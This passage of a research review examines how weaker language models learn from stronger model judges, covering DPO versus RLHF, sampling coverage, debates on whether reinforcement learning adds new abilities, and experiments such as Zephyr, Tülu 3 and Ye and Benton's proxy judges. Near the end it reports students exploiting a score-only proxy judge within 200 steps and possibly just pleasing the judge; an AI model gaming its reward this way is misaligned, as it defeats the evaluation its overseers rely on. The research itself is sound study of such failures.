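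They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a one-billion-parameter model picked the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But it couldn't produce a single valid route, even for networks it had trained on. A student can therefore learn a judge's preferences almost perfectly without learning to produce the answers the judge prefers.

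Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to DPO's reward relying more on particular words. They trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. Separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while DPO's reward ranked about 2% correctly. On ordinary chat data, separate reward models were right 75% of the time and DPO's reward 65%. But when the same models judged maths and code, DPO's reward did better, at 72% to 62%.

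They accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better students than DPO, but they object to using it to explain the difference in ranking accuracy. Swamy and colleagues had counted that difference as evidence for their hypothesis. Reliance on wording might also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L measures exact wording.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces DPO's weakness to the limits of what a student can represent. In the paper's example, a prompt has three answers worth 2, 3 and 1, and the student starts out equally likely to give each. The student has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the labels compare the first answer with the third, DPO makes the first answer more likely and therefore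 makes the second, which is the best, less likely. Once the first answer's probability reaches 51%, the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. A reward model would learn the value of all three answers, and reinforcement learning would then move the parameter the other way, making the best answer more likely.

The two accounts differ on what happens with unlimited labels. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to disappear, because the labels would eventually determine the right behaviour everywhere. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with unlimited, error-free labels. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, online training stayed roughly 10 to 12 points ahead, which fits both accounts because no dataset was close to unlimited. Gopalan and colleagues also corrected DPO by adding variables to its loss. In their tests, the corrected version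 matched human preferences better than ordinary DPO did, so some of the benefit of a separate reward model may be available without one.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins when the models are limited but labels are unlimited:

| | Student can represent the ideal behaviour | Student can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
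| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

The top right cell matters most for a weak student with a good judge. In that case, RLHF finds the best student available, while DPO may not, even if it receives new labels on the student's own answers. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better when they froze half of the student's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

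They also showed that learning a reward can take fewer labels when the reward is simple. Suppose a reward could depend on d features of an answer but depends on only k of them. With n labels, the error of a well-chosen reward-learning method shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first quantity is about a fourteenth of the second, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only two-token answers, and the method that achieves this rate is impractical for large problems. Still, the result supports Swamy and colleagues' central claim, because DPO needs more labels here even though both models can represent what they have to learn.

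*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for SFT. It notes that a maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording or method. A rule for what counts as correct can be much simpler than a description of how one expert writes. The paper proves that ordinary imitation can fail when only the rule is simple, and presents a learning method that succeeds.

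### Larger models and harder judgements

The students in the summarisation experiment had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the advantage might disappear in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO for training models to judge code. GRPO's lead in best-of-n accuracy fell from 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 7 points at 14 billion. Part of the 23-point lead arose because DPO training failed and the model produced unparseable verdicts. These models learned to judge rather than write, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the summarisation results overstate the advantage for larger models.

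Small reward models may also be adequate only for easy judgements. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student worked on maths problems whose answers are hard to verify. Training a model of the same size to judge the student's answers had limited success, and the student didn't improve. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge.

The original puzzle also depends on a fixed set of labels. If a strong model judges the student's new answers throughout training, every verdict adds information, so it is unsurprising that online training does better. A separate reward model then serves mostly to reduce the number of calls to the judge. How well it can replace the judge depends on what determines the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers solutions that include a unit check, a reward model could learn this from a modest number of labels. If the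 verdicts depend on thousands of unrelated facts, it would have to learn each fact separately, much as it would have had to learn each reference summary in the ROUGE-L test.

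## What the student must already be able to produce

Training can reinforce only answers that the student writes, whether a strong model or a reward model judges them. How much the student can learn therefore depends on its coverage, the probability it gives to good answers before training. In theory, the ideal update could make even a one-in-a-million answer common, but a real run draws a limited number of samples and may never include that answer.

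### Coverage and sampling

An answer that the student produces 1% of the time appears in 7.7% of groups of eight samples, according to the pass@k formula. Many GRPO runs use groups of this size.

| Probability of a good answer | Appears in one group of 8 | Appears in ten groups | Groups needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | almost 100% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 55% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 125 |
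| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 125,000 |

A training run that returns to the same problem ten times has a fair chance of finding an answer the student produces 1% of the time, but will almost certainly miss one it produces one time in a million. Larger groups don't help much, because even with 32 answers per group, the one-in-a-million answer would appear only once in about 31,000 groups.

Once a good answer appears, GRPO reinforces it strongly. Because the student uses the same parameters for every problem, this can also improve its answers to similar problems it has never solved.

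Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made the idea of coverage precise. They compare the student's starting distribution p₀ with that of a model g that gives good answers, and define

Cov(N) = P( g(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ≥ N )

where y is an answer drawn from g. This is the share of g's answers that the student writes at least N times less often than g does, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose the student writes g's answers a twentieth as often as g on 80% of prompts, and a millionth as often on the other 20%. Then Cov(100) is 0.2. Picking the best of a few hundred samples would work on most of the first group of prompts and fail on the second, and 10,000 samples would hardly help.

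Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. The usual measure of pre-training progress, how well a model predicts text on average, can be a misleading guide to which student is better to train. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that this measure kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

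### How much a verdict can tell the student

Each verdict also carries very little information. A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when both outcomes are equally likely. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries one bit when the student succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits on average when it succeeds 1% of the time, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong".

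For example, suppose the correct answer to a problem is a string of 20 ones and zeros that only the judge has. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible strings. If the judge returns only "right" or "wrong", a student that guesses at random needs about a million tries on average. Each "wrong" rules out only one string, so a verdict provides about 0.00002 bits of information.

Now suppose the judge compares two strings and prefers the one with more matching bits. The student can start with 20 zeros, change the first bit to a one, and have the judge compare the two versions. If the judge prefers the new version, the first bit is a one, and otherwise it is a zero. Repeating this for each bit determines the whole string in 20 comparisons. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because 19 comparisons have only 2^19 possible combinations of results.

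The student did not write the correct string until the end, and the judge never showed it the string. A judge that can grade partial success can therefore teach a student an answer that the student has never written in full.

Language models in training don't test one bit at a time, but they can still benefit from graded judgements. A random guess matches 10 of the 20 bits on average, while the best of eight random guesses matches about 13. A student that moves towards the best guess in each group will therefore improve steadily, though it will need more than 20 comparisons.

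The example works only if the judge's preferences reflect real progress, which isn't possible for every task. Someone guessing a password, for instance, can't learn from the login screen whether most of the characters were right. The example also requires the student to vary its answers enough to sometimes get each part right, though not necessarily all in the same answer. If it writes a zero in the seventh position in all but one of a million strings, the judge's comparisons can settle the other 19 bits but will almost never reveal that the seventh should be a one.

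Mistakes by the judge increase the number of comparisons needed. If a random quarter of its comparisons are wrong, each carries at most 0.19 bits, and finding the string reliably takes at least 106 comparisons on average. With 60% accuracy, the best model's score on *TASTE*, the minimum is about 690. If the judge always prefers the wrong value for one of the bits, no number of comparisons will correct that bit.

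These limits make preference labels a poor way to teach a model large amounts of new knowledge. The 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summarisation work carry at most 65,000 bits, about the size of a 1,400-word text file. They were enough to improve the summaries because the model could already write and only needed to learn which of its possible summaries people preferred.

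### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and questions about images, with automatic checks as the judge. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (pass@1). But when the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds and one correct answer was enough, the untrained base models overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

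In another run, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Training had made some rare solutions rarer. Sampling more randomly from the trained model didn't restore its lead at high k, so a general loss of variety explains only part of the decline.

The base models might have reached correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On the school maths test GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one sample contained valid reasoning. They also found the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two competition problems.

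They concluded that training had made the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By the same measure, a student that imitated a stronger teacher's solutions did extend the range of solutions it could produce.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied that averaging results over mixed problems can hide new skills, an effect they call the "reranking illusion". Suppose a base model can solve 90 of 100 problems within 256 attempts. Training teaches it to solve four of the other ten, but makes correct answers to five of the original 90 too rare to appear in 256 attempts. Its pass@256 falls from 90% to 89%, which hides the four gains. They add that training gives a model little incentive to learn a new skill when its existing skills already earn rewards.

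Training may also have been too short. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite ProRL as evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL, a 2025 project, used longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu asks whether the model ever writes a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to take. This gives three cases:

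- **Amplification:** the student can do every step and sometimes writes a complete solution.
- **Composition-limited:** the student can do every step but rarely or never combines them into a solution.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the student can't reliably do at least one of the steps.

The boundaries between the cases are not sharp. Reinforcing a solution that appears once in five attempts and reinforcing one that appears once in 100,000 are both amplification, but the second is much harder.

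### Amplification

The results of Yue and colleagues mostly fit this case. So does an experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which followed 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. In both tests, the model always chose the most likely token. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. In short runs, much of the improvement came from learning to format answers properly. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

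Two studies of search agents report larger changes. An agent is a model that takes several actions, such as looking up documents, before it answers. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model from Z.ai, to search document collections. They measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the agent's score on a single attempt matched the original model's best of 8, and its best of 2 beat the original's best of 16.

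The researchers also sorted a set of search questions by how often the original model solved them in 16 attempts. Of the questions the original model never solved, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. They had left these questions out of training, so what the model learned from other questions had carried over to them.

However, 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't solve a question. A model with a 4% chance of success on each attempt fails all 16 about half the time, so the original model would have solved some of the 37.2% if the researchers had simply sampled it again. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up at larger values of k than those used here. The results show a large improvement at a realistic number of attempts, but they don't show that the original model was unable to produce the new solutions.

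Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 attempts and varied the number of searches allowed in each. They call this measure pass@(k, T), where T is the maximum number of rounds of search. Answering "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" usually takes two searches, because the agent must find the director's name before looking up the nationality. Extra attempts don't solve this problem if each allows only one search.

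With up to five rounds of search, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 afterwards. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, and the trained model did better only when allowed more attempts per question. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Imitating expert searches on the same training questions lowered the number solved to 73.

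Zhai and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do. The trained model solved five questions that the original model did not, and failed one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also explain the gain as a shift towards search strategies the original model already used, with little change in the range of strategies. If so, the original model could already produce solutions to the five questions, but too rarely for them to appear in 64 attempts, and training made them more frequent.

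### Composition-limited problems

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks where researchers control what the student knows. Yuan and colleagues invented 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to apply each function separately without seeing its definition. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only correct final answers. The test problems combined functions that were not used in this second stage.

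Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on either. A model trained only on single functions reached about 90% on those but almost zero on chains of three or more. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The model reached 35% on three-step problems, provided it had already learned the game's basic operations.

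The type of training mattered too. In rejection fine-tuning, a student learns to imitate its own answers that passed the check. A model trained this way on the same two-function problems solved only 15% of new ones, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three functions. Both methods trained the student on its own attempts, but reinforcement learning also made it less likely to repeat the ones that failed.

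Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examined this difference by training a small model from scratch on a system of symbol-replacement rules, which let them check every step it took. With reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at single steps, then combined several steps into valid shortcuts that it reused. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After training, it could find short solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

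That comparison addresses part of the objection to *KARL*, because it gives the starting model far more attempts. The model could produce the solutions, but only rarely, and a student that needs more than a thousand attempts can't use them in practice.

Several other studies also found that students have to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate maths skills well through reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills did not reliably teach the model to combine them.

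Developers can create such practice from ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. After training on these pairs, a four-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

Skills a model gains in training may not transfer to problems that need a different kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training, it solved 60–70% of tests with new combinations of features such as gravity and a moving box, up from almost none. It still scored close to zero on tests that needed a different kind of solution.

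*Select and Improve* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies. The researchers trained some models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards and others by working backwards. Reinforcement learning then extended each model's skill from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine. But a model that knew only one strategy stopped improving at 50–60% accuracy and never learned the other. A model that had seen both strategies did better because reinforcement learning taught it which one to use on each problem.

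This is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't contradict the gains Yuan and colleagues measured. Their student got better at applying known functions in sequence, which is narrower than inventing a new method.

Training on combinations also fails if the combinations are too difficult at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone on chains of four string functions never reached 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40% for chains drawn from all 21 functions, and to 48% for chains drawn from 11 simpler ones. Reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61%. The two-function problems that Yuan and colleagues used must have been easy enough for their student to solve occasionally, or GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce.

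### A test with small models

Qu tested the three cases on models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used five-digit strings and two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41927 becomes 19274. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 41927 becomes 71927. Each problem required two to four operations in a given order, with at least one of each kind.

Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward required every step to be correct. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt at 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

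| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving digits, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving digits, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
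| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The three models that had learned both operations separately performed each one almost perfectly. Yet two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the operations successfully.

Gemma improved to 48% even though it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, also with 64 attempts each. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. This is direct evidence that a student can learn to solve problems it had never solved, as long as it occasionally succeeds on similar ones.

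When the student already succeeded occasionally, reinforcement learning could also increase the range of problems it could solve. For Qwen2.5 trained on both operations and 300 combined examples, pass@64 rose from 53% to 97%. For Qwen3 with the same training, pass@64 was already 89% and most of the gain was in single-attempt accuracy, as expected from Qu's account of amplification.

One result doesn't fit the division neatly. Models that saw digit addition only inside 300 combined examples still failed almost every test of that operation alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved with training. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that the student has only in context. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that testing the parts predicts anything the rate of complete solutions doesn't. The experiment is stronger evidence that coverage matters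 than that the two kinds of failure are distinct.

### Acquisition-limited problems

When a student lacks one of the necessary steps, more practice with a judge is unlikely to help. In Qu's test, the models that had learned only to move digits stayed at zero. A missing fact, such as the name of an invented medicine, is even harder to learn this way.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit by adding a little teaching. They sampled up to 256 answers to each problem to find out which ones a model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems, ten that it had solved only after many attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on problems in a range of difficulty that suited it. They repeated this cycle three times.

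The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three maths tests by 9.8 points across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the models failed to solve 538 test problems within 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

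Ordinary reinforcement learning can extend the range of some models and shrink that of others, though the average hides this. On the 2025 AIME competition, it raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On another maths test, it lowered the pass@256 of a Llama model from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The curriculum's success suggests that a student may need only a little teaching if it can learn the rest from a judge. It doesn't show what a student can learn from judgements alone, because this student also saw a teacher's solutions. A stronger model could also help without writing solutions, by choosing problems that the student sometimes solves, but this would work only for skills that the student can build from simpler ones.

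### From automatic checks to preferences

Almost all of these studies used automatic checks or reference answers to set the reward. Yuan et al. and Qu used programs, Zhai et al. required an exact match with a known answer, and *KARL* scored answers against a list of facts from a reference. None of them trained a student purely on another model's preferences.

Coverage also limits preference training. But when all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a judge can still rank them, which provides a signal that a right-or-wrong check can't. If the judge prefers the attempt that got furthest, the student can improve as it did with the hidden string. This should help most on composition-limited problems, where the student can produce each part and the judge can identify which attempts combine more of them. Qu also suggests rewarding intermediate steps on these problems.

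Whether preference training works depends on which qualities the judge rewards. Among eight failed proofs, one judge may prefer the proof with a useful first step and another the proof with the best layout. Layout, length and tone vary in nearly every group of answers, so training can start changing them at once if the judge rewards them. Correct solutions that the student rarely produces appear in few groups, so the judge has few chances to reward them. Preference training is therefore likely to change a student's style sooner than it adds difficult abilities, even if the judge rewards both.

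Low coverage also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a student solves a problem correctly 0.1% of the time and makes one persuasive mistake 5% of the time. The judge accepts every correct solution, but also accepts the mistake. The mistake appears in 34% of groups of eight attempts, and a correct solution in 0.8%. Because both earn the same reward, even the ideal update would leave the mistake 50 times as common as the correct solution. If an automatic check rejected the mistake, only the correct solution would be reinforced.

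## Experiments with a stronger judge and a weaker student

In a clean test of learning from a stronger judge, the student would write every answer it trains on, and the judge would only judge them. A different evaluator would then test the student, because a student can learn to satisfy one judge's preferences without improving at anything else. The evaluation would also distinguish between changes in style, gains in reliability, and new abilities. Most published experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

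### Small models trained on GPT-4's preferences

Cui and colleagues (2023) were among the first to collect a strong model's judgements on a large scale. They had four models, chosen from a pool of 17, answer each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short criticism of each. Cui and colleagues published the results as a dataset called UltraFeedback.

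Later that year, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face used UltraFeedback to train a chat model called Zephyr from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first trained this student to imitate conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. They then paired the highest-scoring UltraFeedback answer to each prompt with one of the other three and trained the student on these pairs with DPO. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on human preferences, scored 6.86. Zephyr was weaker at maths and programming.

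Zephyr showed that developers could replace human labels with GPT-4's, but it's weak evidence about learning from a judge. The student wrote none of the answers in the pairs, and GPT-4 wrote some of them, so the student may have learned partly by imitation. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also graded the test, and its grades don't separate style from other qualities.

### Feedback compared with imitation

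If a strong model is available, is it better used to judge a student's answers or to write answers for the student to copy? Sharma and colleagues compared the two in 2024. They used about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. Their students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families, and they trained copies of each in three ways:

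- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then training with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the requests

They also ran the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. They tested the students on AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator compares a student's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The evaluator was always the model that had judged the training pairs, and it used the same instructions.

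Training a student on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise its win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But with every base model, students that imitated GPT-4 or Claude did at least as well as those trained on feedback.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher. When GPT-4 wrote the initial examples as well as judging the pairs, training on its preferences improved little or not at all on imitation alone. The smaller number of examples in the feedback recipe doesn't explain this, because Llama 7B did almost as well after imitating answers to 10% of the requests as after imitating answers to all of them.

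GPT-4 was both judge and evaluator, which should have favoured the students trained on its feedback. This makes the success of imitation more convincing, but the ten-point gain is weaker evidence because some of it may only reflect a better fit to GPT-4's preferences.

The pairs are another problem, because each one compared an answer from the teacher, GPT-3.5, with one from the student. If GPT-4 usually preferred the GPT-3.5 answer, much of the feedback stage was further imitation of GPT-3.5. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since plain imitation of GPT-3.5 did worse. But the student may have learned from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, regardless of GPT-4's judgments. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, always choosing the larger model's answer worked about as well as using a strong judge.

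### Why feedback fell short

Part of the reason may be coverage, meaning how often the student's own answers include very good ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices, and another learned from perfectly accurate preferences between 500,000 pairs of its own choices. The second copy improved but stayed well below the first, because its pairs contained almost no very good answers.

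If poor answers were the main limit, a weak student should learn more from pairs that contain a better student's answers. To test this, the researchers swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, with these win rates:

| Student | Trained on pairs with Llama's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

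Changing the pairs made a difference of 2.6 points, which could be chance, compared with 23.5 points for changing the student. The researchers suggest that what a model can learn from preferences depends more on its pre-training than on the particular answers in the pairs. However, every pair in both datasets included a GPT-3.5 answer, so half of the text came from the same source.

In another experiment, the student learned only from scores on its own new answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to GPT-4's preferences and used it to train Mistral 7B with PPO. The best of five runs raised the win rate by 3.4 points and the worst lowered it by 0.9, while DPO raised it by 14.4. They suspect their small computing budget limited PPO's results.

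The reward model may also have been part of the problem. It agreed with 84% of GPT-4's choices on new pairs of answers, but every pair had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student. A reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising which model wrote each answer, which would be little help in comparing two answers by the same student.

These results don't contradict the earlier successes of RLHF. In those projects, the student first imitated examples written by people, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that people often write worse answers than the best they would recognise. Training on preferences can then improve a student that has imitated a weak teacher, as GPT-4's preferences did for students that had imitated GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues also expect AI feedback to work better when the judge is accurate and the student sometimes gives very good answers.

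### Judging the student's own answers

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a clean test. The student was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. During training, it wrote two answers to each prompt, a much larger PaLM 2 picked the better one, and the student took a DPO step on that pair. The student therefore never trained on the judge's text during this stage.

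People compared the student's summaries of Reddit posts with those of a model that had only imitated examples and two models trained with RLHF or RLAIF. They chose the student's summary as the best of the four 58% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The student had learned something that people valued from a stronger model's choices alone, though we can't tell from these preferences whether the improvement was in style or in accuracy.

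The Allen Institute for AI provided better evidence on accuracy with Tülu 3 (2024), a family of open models. Its developers collected several answers to each prompt, some from the student and some from other models, and had GPT-4o rate them. They turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained the student with DPO. The scores of the eight-billion-parameter student before and after this stage were:

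| Test | Evaluator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GPT-4 model | 12.4 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Answer key | 76.2 | 84.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | Answer key | 31.5 | 42.0 |
| PopQA (facts) | Answer key | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| HumanEval (code, ten attempts) | Unit tests | 86.2 | 83.9 |

The student improved most on the test judged by another language model, which may reward style, but it also solved more maths problems, which were graded against an answer key. Its factual knowledge didn't improve, as expected if a judge can only choose among facts that appear in the answers. Its HumanEval score fell by about four problems, too few to mean much.

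The maths gains may not come from GPT-4o's preferences alone. Other models had written some of the preferred solutions, so the student may have improved by imitating those solutions. The maths scores also come from one attempt per problem, so they don't show whether the student gained a new ability or became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

A rubric gives the judge specific criteria to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions. The student wrote all the answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against criteria that stronger OpenAI models had written with the help of reference answers. Compared with a student trained on the judge's overall ratings, it had a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, where a language model grades medical advice against doctors'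 criteria, and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. The larger gain was on HealthBench, whose grading resembles the training reward.

### Scores and written feedback from a frontier model

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used frontier models to judge much weaker students throughout training, on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged those. The judge wrote a detailed assessment of each answer before scoring it.

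The researchers first trained the students with GRPO directly on the judge's scores. After roughly 100,000 scored answers, the students' scores had risen by 39 points out of 100 on stories and by 18 on research plans. The students trained only on their own answers and never received the judge's assessments. With further training, their answers became repetitive, so the researchers stopped the runs by hand.

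This is the most direct test of a weak student with a strong judge, and the gains are large. But the same Opus models supplied the rewards and evaluated the results, so it is harder to tell whether the stories and plans were that much better. The *TASTE* study, which Benton co-wrote, found that its best model judge agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of clear-cut pairs of research proposals. Haiku may have learned to write better plans, or just to include features that Opus scores highly.

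Some of the improvement seems to have required training rather than clearer instructions. The researchers also used the judge's feedback to rewrite the student's prompt without changing its parameters. This achieved a quarter of the gain from training for research plans and none of it for stories. Ye and Benton nevertheless describe their aim as eliciting abilities from the models, but they didn't test whether the students could already occasionally write equally good answers.

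Their main purpose was to use the expensive judge less often. They replaced it during training with a proxy judge, which was a copy of the student model, and used Opus's written feedback to improve the proxy. They measured success as a share of the gain from training directly on Opus's scores:

| Judge used in training | Stories: share of gain | Plans: share of gain | Opus assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
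| Opus itself | 100% (39 points) | 100% (18 points) | About 100,000 |
| Copy of the student | 8% | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Copy with a rubric written by Opus | Up to 35% | About 35% | 30 to 50 times fewer |
| Copy fine-tuned on Opus's assessments | About 80% | 100% | 10 to 20 times fewer |

The rubrics helped with stories but not with plans, where a copy of Haiku judged just as well without one. Even for stories, rewriting the rubric after the first round of training brought no further improvement. Fine-tuning worked much better, probably because it could change how the proxy judged, while a rubric could only list what to look for.

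Opus's written reasons mattered more than its scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the scores, the student learned to exploit it within 200 steps, and did so again after every update. Proxies that learned to reproduce Opus's reasoning lasted much longer. A proxy that learned from the written feedback alone did as well as one that learned from both the feedback and the scores. A score of 62 doesn't indicate whether the plot or the dialogue was weak, so the proxy has to infer the reason, and a student can exploit its wrong inferences.

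Each method had only one or two runs, and results varied between runs with identical data. This probably doesn't affect the comparison between fine-tuned proxies and rubrics on the story task, where the differences are large.

The experiments so far differ in ways that affect what their results can show:

| Experiment | Who wrote the answers | Judge | Evaluator | Kind of gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
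| Zephyr | Other models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Style and reliability together |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, and the student | GPT-4 or Claude | Same as judge | Style and reliability together |
| Online AI feedback | Student | Large PaLM 2 | People | Style and reliability together |
| Tülu 3 | Student and other models | GPT-4o | Answer keys, unit tests and a GPT-4 model | Mostly reliability |
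| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Student | GPT-4o-mini | Language model and answer key | Both together; reliability on GPQA |
| Ye and Benton | Student | Claude Opus | Same as judge | Style and reliability together |

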